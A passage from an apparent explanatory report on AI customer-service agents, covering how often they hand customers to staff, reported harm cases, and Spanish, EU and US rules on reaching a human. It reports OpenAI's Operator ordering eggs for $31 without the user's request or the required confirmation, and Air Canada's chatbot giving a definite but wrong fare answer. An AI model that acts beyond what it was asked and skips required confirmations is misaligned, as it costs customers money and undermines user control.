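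The bank restored jobs, but callers had been able to reach staff throughout. More calls to staff could mean that the bot often failed or that more customers were phoning. The bot's handoff rate would have helped settle the dispute, but the bank didn't publish one.

Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, had a chatbot that could handle about 47% of customer-service enquiries, but instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs it retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. A company can keep its staff after automating nearly half of its enquiries, or cut jobs while the number of calls rises, so news about jobs is poor evidence about handoffs.

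IBTimes UK also cites a CNBC report that about half of the companies that replaced employees with AI went through a costly reversal. Even if that is right, the figure leaves out companies like Ingka that hadn't replaced people, and it doesn't show how many customers the companies' agents handed to staff before or after the reversal.

### Harm from missing handoffs and confirmations

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused his refund request. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument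 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The chatbot, which predated ChatGPT by a few weeks, only answered questions, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here. An employee who knew the fare rules could still have prevented the loss, but Moffatt had no reason to ask for one because the chatbot's answer sounded definite. Handoff rules triggered by frustration or repeated questions wouldn't have helped either.

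The equivalent case for browser agents is Operator's purchase of a dozen eggs for $31. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler had asked it only to find cheap eggs, but it ordered them without the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required. Air Canada's chatbot had only given bad advice, whereas Operator acted, but both customers learned of the mistake after it had cost them money.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

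Journalists report a reversal when the company is well known and has boasted about its AI. A small retailer doesn't make the news when it adds two people to its support desk or removes its phone number. Suppose 1,000 companies introduce AI support agents and 30 later bring staff back. If newspapers cover ten of the reversals and ten of the successes, readers might conclude that half of such projects fail, when the true share is 3%.

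Harm cases are probably underreported. Most customers who lose a few hundred dollars through a wrong answer won't go to a tribunal, and some never find out that the answer was wrong. Fowler's case became public because he noticed the eggs and had a newspaper column. The reported cases still show how failures happen, and Moffatt's established that, at least before that tribunal, a company has to answer for what its chatbot tells customers.

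### Laws on reaching a person

Spain's *Ley 10/2025*, published in the state gazette (BOE, 2025), is the most detailed of the laws described here. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act is much newer, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* summarises its rule on chatbots. In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025.

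| | Who must offer a person | When | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Providers of basic services such as energy, water and transport, whatever their size; other large companies selling to consumers in Spain | Whenever the customer asks, from the start of the contact | Fines under general consumer law | In force since 28 December 2025; companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
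| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Companies selling to consumers online | When an existing customer can't find a solution | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
| US, Keep Call Centers in America Act | Businesses that use AI or overseas staff for customer service | When the customer asks; the person must be in the United States | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission | A bill, not a law |

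#### Spain

The Spanish law covers companies outside the basic services, including those based abroad, if they have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. These companies may use a chatbot, but not as their only channel, and it must let the customer ask for a person at any point. The law defines that person as someone who answers the customer directly and in real time, so an employee who approves Fin's draft behind the scenes would not satisfy the customer's request.

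The law also requires companies to attend to 95% of requests for a person "on average" within three minutes, which is ambiguous. Suppose that out of 100 customers who ask, 70 wait one minute, 25 wait seven minutes and five never get through. The 95 who got through waited about 2.6 minutes on average, so the company might claim to comply, although a quarter of those who asked waited more than twice the limit. The law firm Monlex (2026) uses the stricter reading and advises companies to measure whether 95% of requests take less than three minutes.

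Customer service must be open during the company's business hours, which for an online business are the hours when customers can buy something. Read literally, this rule requires an online shop that takes orders at 3 a.m. to have someone answering requests then. That would close a gap in products like Fin, which may leave a customer with no fallback if no employee is online.

Banks and telecommunications companies follow their own sector rules first. The rules for financial firms also ban automated answering as the only channel, but firms need only answer calls as quickly as their staff and technology allow. Klarna has a Swedish banking licence, so these looser rules would probably apply to its Spanish customers.

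Companies outside the financial sector face fines under Spain's general consumer law and regional laws if they break the law, and the burden of proof is on them. They must also measure the quality of their customer service each year, hire an accredited auditor to check the results and publish the audit on their website. Smaller providers of basic services can do this every two years. To show that it met the three-minute standard, a company has to count how many customers asked for a person. The law doesn't clearly require companies to publish that count, but if they do, Spain could have the first audited public figures on how often customers of AI support ask for a person.

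#### The European Union

European consumer law already requires online sellers to give contact details that let customers reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. It is less clear how far a chatbot can meet this requirement. Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a blog post by a software vendor, reports that the EU's Court of Justice accepts a chatbot on one condition, while the legal blog Inside Privacy states that a chatbot can't be the only contact channel. Inside Privacy also notes that the EU had no cross-sector right to human contact.

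Some countries have narrower rights. In July 2026, the Connaught Telegraph reported that people in Ireland would be able to insist on speaking to a person when shopping by phone (*New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot*). Wilson (2026) attributed the change to EU rules (*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*).

The Digital Fairness Act would create a broader right, but probably not soon. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. There is no timeline, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The act is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028, according to *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a commentary on the law-firm directory Legal 500.

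The proposal also covers confirmations. Article 26 applies to traders that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them, such as a shopping agent. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the user would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none, and could change that choice at any time. OpenAI's current browser rules require a confirmation for every payment, so they don't offer the last option.

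Whatever the user chose, the agent's provider would still have to disclose any payment it receives for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest with the shop, and get her approval. Suppose a household lets an agent place 52 weekly grocery orders without asking. If the agent's provider earns a commission from the grocer, the household would have to confirm all 52. If the agent is funded by a subscription instead, the household might confirm none. A difference in confirmation rates between the two agents would then reflect how their providers make money, not how well either agent shops.

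#### The United States

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) reported in August that states were passing laws to guarantee access to a person, and criticised the federal government for leaving some consumers stuck with chatbots. The Senate bill aims to protect American jobs as well as customers. A company that connected every caller to a person in the Philippines within seconds could still break the bill's rule if a customer asked for someone in the United States.

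### What a legal minimum does to the handoff rate

None of these laws fixes the share of conversations that must go to staff. They give customers a right to ask, so the minimum depends on how many do. If *r* is the share of customers who ask for a person whatever the agent can do, and *p* is the share of the other conversations that the agent resolves, then

handoff rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)

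This assumes that every unresolved conversation goes to an employee. Suppose 15% of customers always ask for a person, and compare a company that ignores these requests with one that has to honour them:

| Share the agent can resolve | Handoff rate if the company ignores requests | Handoff rate if it honours them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 49% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 19% |

As the agent improves from 60% to 95%, the first company's handoff rate falls by almost 90%, while the second company's falls by only about 60%. Even with a perfect agent, the second company's rate would be 15%, because those customers are exercising their right to reach a person. At 95%, the agent fails on about 4% of the second company's conversations, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that it was failing on almost a fifth.

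The EU proposal would have a weaker effect because it gives the right to reach a person to customers who can't find a solution. If companies apply it narrowly, fewer people will qualify as agents improve, and the handoff rate could fall almost as far as it would without the law. In Spain, customers have the right from the first message, so the rate there will fall below *r* only if they stop wanting a person, which may happen as they get used to better agents.

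The Spanish law will also complicate comparisons over time. If a company has to add a visible button for reaching a person before the December deadline, its handoff rate could jump in January 2027 without any change in the agent. Intercom's resolution rate might not fall, because Intercom now excludes customers who ask for a person before asking anything else. The automation rate would fall as more customers used the button.

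A right to reach a person also makes a low handoff rate easier to interpret. If customers can always reach a person within three minutes and only 5% do, most of the others probably didn't want one. If the option to reach a person is hidden, the same 5% could mean that the agent is very good or that customers couldn't find a way past it.
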